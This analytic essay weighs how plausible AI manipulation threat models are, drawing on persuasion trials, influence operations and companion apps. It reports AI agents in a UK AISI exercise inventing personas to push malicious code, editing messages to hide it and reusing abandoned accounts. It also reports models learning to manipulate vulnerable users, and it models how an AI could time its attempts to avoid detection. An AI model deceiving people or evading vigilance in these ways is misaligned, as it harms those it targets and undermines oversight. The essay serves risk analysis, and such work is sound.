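A threat model with bad answers to all five questions describes a precise causal chain. Good answers make it more plausible that a plan could work, but they don't show that any AI would want to carry it out. The table gives the answers for a typical version of each of six threat models.

| Kind of manipulation | Events that must all happen | Repeatable? | Results seen before the next move? | Does a failure end it? | Other routes? |
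|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One remark that sets off a distant chain | Very many | No | No | Yes | No |
| Choosing words by simulating the listener's brain | Few, but one may be impossible | In the simulation | Only simulated results | Yes, if the simulation is wrong | Few |
| Persuading one person over a long conversation | Few | Yes, until she leaves | Yes, after every reply | Sometimes | Other arguments |
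| Approaching many people until some comply | Few for each person | Yes | Usually | Only if someone raises the alarm | Many |
| Shifting the opinions of a large public | Few, but they include reaching the public | Yes | Slowly and roughly | Rarely | Many |
| Slowly gained trust and dependence | Few, spread over months | Yes | Yes | Only if it destroys the trust | Several |

The AI that relies on one remark has the worst answer in every column. The cases in the other rows need evidence as well as good answers, because being able to try again helps little if the attempts almost never work.

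### Simulating the listener's brain

An AI could avoid a long causal chain if it could predict one listener extremely well. It would simulate her brain, try thousands of remarks on the simulation and then use the one that worked best. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos makes it impossible to simulate a particular brain, and they argue on their AI Impacts page that this method would then fail.

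They also doubt that an AI could design an image or text to trigger one exact response in a person, since that response may be unpredictable. They think the best models of people may be rules of thumb like the ones we use when we put ourselves in someone else's position. A superintelligence might know better rules, but that wouldn't make it arbitrarily good at persuasion. They suggest checking this against the most effective cases of people brainwashing each other. They hadn't yet studied those cases, but they guess that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low.

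Heninger and Johnson's argument rules out a method that a manipulator may not need. A criminal who phones pensioners pretending to be from their bank wants them to read out a security code. He doesn't care which words they use or what they think about before they do. Heninger and Johnson accept that some behaviour is predictable, and this helps manipulators as much as anyone else.

Brainwashing is also a poor test of the limits of manipulation in many threat models, because it usually means making one unwilling person believe something she would normally reject, whereas the caller needs only one person in a hundred to make a small mistake.

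Researchers have already tested a crude substitute for simulating the listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that no model had tried to persuade. The researchers then used 56,283 of these conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

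This method made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. One small enough to run on a laptop improved from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues think a wider choice of replies would have helped more. Choosing words by their predicted effect therefore works without a simulated brain, but so far the gains have been modest.

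### Persuading one person in a conversation

The 2025 conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the last of the three experiments, the commercial models shifted people's views by 8.6 to 11.8 points. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Personal information made very little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the much larger British study.

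These results suggest that an AI can persuade people without knowing much about them. They don't cover an AI that has talked to the same person every day for a year and knows about her divorce, her debts and her estranged brother.

Supplying a lot of information increased persuasion more than personalisation did. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than facts, and some of these approaches did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

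Conversations with AI have also shifted voters' preferences during real election campaigns. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, supporters of the opposing candidate moved about ten points. All these effects were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. However, Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not be the same in an ordinary campaign.

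### Against debaters and canvassers

A later series of trials, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people. They included professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and four world debating champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

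| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made 54% more checkable claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

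The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's reply length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This result gives Heninger and Johnson some support. At human speed and length, the AI was no more persuasive than the best human persuaders, as we would expect if the ceiling on persuasion in a short exchange is fairly low. But we can't tell where the ceiling is from a tie between today's models and today's debaters. AI also writes at full speed in ordinary use, so the larger effects found at that speed are the relevant ones for most threat models.

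AI could also change what people did. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The decision was real, but only £1 was at stake, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same people would hand over their savings or break a rule at work.

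### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. In a follow-up five to ten months after the 2026 trials, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations also disappeared after about four and a half months.

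Because the effects of persuasion fade, a manipulator who needs a voter to feel the same way in six months has to keep talking to her. This is a serious obstacle to changing a society's opinions but almost no obstacle to fraud, since someone who needs a password can stop as soon as he has it.

### Persuasion with false claims

Much of the persuasion in these experiments came from argument, which isn't manipulation if the arguments are honest. But many of the claims were false. Only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between political sides even when instructed to be truthful.

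In the 2026 trials, participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summed up the two 2025 studies as showing that AIs persuade equally well whether they tell the truth or lie. In the British study, telling a model to make up information produced more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. The falsehoods may be mostly a by-product of making many claims quickly.

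Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They had 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India talk to a model about public policy, finance or health. The model used manipulative tactics when instructed to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. But the results varied between topics and countries, and using the tactics more often didn't consistently make the model more successful.

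An AI that only wants to win an argument may therefore have little to gain from manipulation. An AI has more reason to deceive people when the truth would make them refuse, for instance if it wants them to approve something harmful.

### Approaching many people until some comply

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found that several AI agents had tried to deceive real people. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents were working on a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. The testers had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change.

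The maintainer refused. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also contacted other people directly. A later agent found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

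The agent tried one approach, saw the response and tried another, much like the boxed AI in the first section that kept track of who responded. It didn't need to predict anyone in detail to do any of this. No one had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it believe that it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means, but it behaved similarly in runs without that mistake.

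How often this would happen elsewhere is much less certain. Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of them among the 43 runs of its own model, Mythos 5, and the tenth involved an OpenAI model. The testers had removed safeguards that the public versions of these models have, and the exercise encouraged the agents to behave like attackers.

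The agent may also have believed that the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation to test this. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real person outside the test didn't make it attack less often.

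Believing that the situation was simulated therefore seems a poor excuse, though the belief might still have influenced the model. Newer versions attacked less, but they also said more often that someone was testing them, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

### The odds of succeeding before being caught

An AI that approaches many people also gives many people a chance to report it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s. If an attempt fails, there is a probability d that someone detects the effort and stops it. Otherwise the AI is back where it started and tries again. Its chance P of succeeding before anyone stops it is then

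P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P

and solving for P gives

P = s ÷ (s + (1 − s)d)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% of failures detected | 20% of failures detected | 50% of failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Whether an AI gets what it wants depends mainly on how its success rate compares with the share of its failures that people notice. An AI that succeeds in 5% of its attempts will probably get what it wants if people notice 2% of its failures, has an even chance if they notice about 5%, and probably won't if they notice 20%.

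Detection is even more effective when the AI needs several successes. If it has to win over three people one after another, its chance of success is P cubed, which is 0.38 if people detect 2% of its failures and 0.009 if they detect 20%. Moderate vigilance therefore almost rules out even a plan that needs three helpers, which is short compared with Oakland's 70 clearances.

The formula assumes that s and d stay the same, but people often become more suspicious. Suppose the chance of detection starts at 2% and doubles after each failure, so that a seventh failure would certainly be detected. An AI with a 5% chance of success at each attempt would then succeed 23% of the time overall instead of 72%. Detection could rise like this if colleagues tell each other about odd requests. The AI might also learn from its failures, which would raise s.

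A planner can respond to good detection by making fewer and better attempts, just as a gambler in an unfavourable game does better with a few large bets than with many small ones. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (s) and a 20% chance of detection (d), a planner that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught has a 21% chance of success. A single well-prepared attempt with a 25% chance would be better.

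The UK case shows two other limits of the formula. First, defenders can catch an AI before any of its attempts has failed. The alarm came from monitoring that detected unusual data leaving a test computer, not from any of the people the agent had tried to deceive. Second, an AI that needed only two days would have finished before the alert. The testers stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

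Some failed attempts at manipulation also leave nothing to detect. Someone who argues with a chatbot about rent controls for ten minutes and keeps her opinion will probably just close the window, whereas a maintainer who suspects malicious code has a clear reason to warn others.

### Moving a large public

A campaign aimed at public opinion can succeed even if it fails to persuade thousands of people, because it doesn't matter which people change their minds. The average response is also easier to predict than any one person's. The difficulty is getting enough people's attention.

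If political conversations with an AI reached one voter in 20 and moved each of them by four points, the electorate's average would move by 0.2 points. If the effect faded as much as in the 2026 trials, about 0.03 points would remain some months later. That could matter in an extremely close election but would be too small to notice in most.

Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. Messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more. Participants in their study were paid, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a political campaign that much time. Labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive, so labels may offer little protection to people who do have these conversations.

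In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns. In one, Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the centre hired local people who apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

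The Iranian operators offered articles to news sites under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen sites published or republished nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, but these attracted few views or replies. The articles had a better chance of being read because the sites already had readers, and one site had nearly two million Facebook followers.

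Both campaigns had many routes to their goal. If one editor turned down an article, the operators could send it to another, and the first editor had little reason to suspect a government was involved. But using ChatGPT exposed the operators to a common-cause failure, since OpenAI could link their different identities through the accounts and ban them all together.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. They were the first it considered high-impact. In June, OpenAI had described a campaign of Chinese origin against American data centres, but it found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity.

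An official's denial shows that a claim spread, but not that anyone believed it. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns change public opinion. People also planned both October campaigns. According to OpenAI, they closely resembled complex operations from before generative AI, with some of the work made easier. They are therefore better evidence of what people can do with AI than of what an AI would do on its own.

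The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar judgement about manipulation in general. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. Trials published since then have strengthened the first finding more than the second.

### Trust and dependence that build up slowly

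An AI can manipulate people much more easily if they already trust it. Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year is more likely to do what it suggests and less likely to report a strange suggestion. If trust raises s from 5% to 20% and lowers d from 20% to 2%, the chance of succeeding before being caught rises from 0.21 to 0.93. Fortitude's planners used the same advantage when they passed their stories through agents the Germans trusted.

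The AI wouldn't have to plan any of this. It could be useful for a year because its developers trained it to be, and gain trust as a side effect. That makes early detection difficult, because an honest assistant would have behaved the same way until the betrayal.

The best evidence on dependence comes from people who use chatbots for company. In 2025, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). People who used it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. The *International AI Safety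 Report 2026* says that companion apps have tens of millions of users and a small share show such patterns.

Some companion apps pressure users who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly 40% of them, the chatbot responded with guilt, neediness, a hint that it had something more to tell or a similar tactic. In experiments, these responses led users to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the more obvious tactics made them more inclined to quit the app. Pressure can therefore prolong a conversation by a few minutes while damaging the trust that a longer plan would need.

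Training can produce manipulation of this kind without foresight. A developer who rewards a model whenever users approve of its answers will strengthen whatever earns approval, including flattery and comforting lies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

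Real users may be harder to exploit than simulated ones, but companies have already released models that flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

In such cases, the repeated attempts take place during training. The developer's system tries many responses, measures users' reactions and keeps the responses that work. This is a closed loop even if the finished model never plans beyond the current conversation. Of the six threat models, this one requires the least planning ability from the AI, and companies have a commercial reason to build the loop. It remains unclear whether the loop leads to anything worse than flattery and wasted time.

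### Harm without a planner

The polycrisis model that Bales explores does not require a planner. It rests on three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will make each other much worse, and that together they will amount to a catastrophe. The harms he considers include lower wages and accidents in critical infrastructure as well as deliberate misuse.

Manipulation could make several of these harms worse. Attackers can trick an employee into giving them access to a company's computers, steal private messages and use them for blackmail. If false stories have already made people distrust the news, they may ignore an accurate warning about the attack. Each person involved might want only money, votes or attention.

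Suppose, using invented numbers, that four harms would each do 10 units of damage alone, and that each pair adds another 5 because the two harms make each other worse. The total is 4 × 10 + 6 × 5, or 70. If a government prevents one of the four, the total falls to 3 × 10 + 3 × 5, or 45. Preventing that harm therefore reduces the total by 25, even though it would have done only 10 units of damage alone.

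The five questions only partly fit this model. The catastrophe requires all three of Bales's claims to be true, but many combinations of harms could make them true, so preventing one harm might not prevent the outcome. The detection formula doesn't apply because no one is making attempts, which leaves no failure to notice and no culprit to stop.

Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and mostly sets aside ways AI could help, such as finding security flaws before attackers do. He also assumes that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents won't pursue one goal without limit. His model therefore doesn't depend on an AI trying to seize power, which makes it useful to readers who doubt that any will.

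The claim that the harms will add up to a catastrophe has the least evidence behind it. Bales himself notes that disinformation had probably had little effect on election results by early 2025. He also described AI-generated text as roughly as persuasive as human writing, though the 2026 trials have made that description out of date for conversations. Societies also respond to harm. Banks refund fraud victims and change their checks, and newspapers correct false stories. Whether the harms keep reinforcing each other depends on whether these corrections work faster than the damage spreads.
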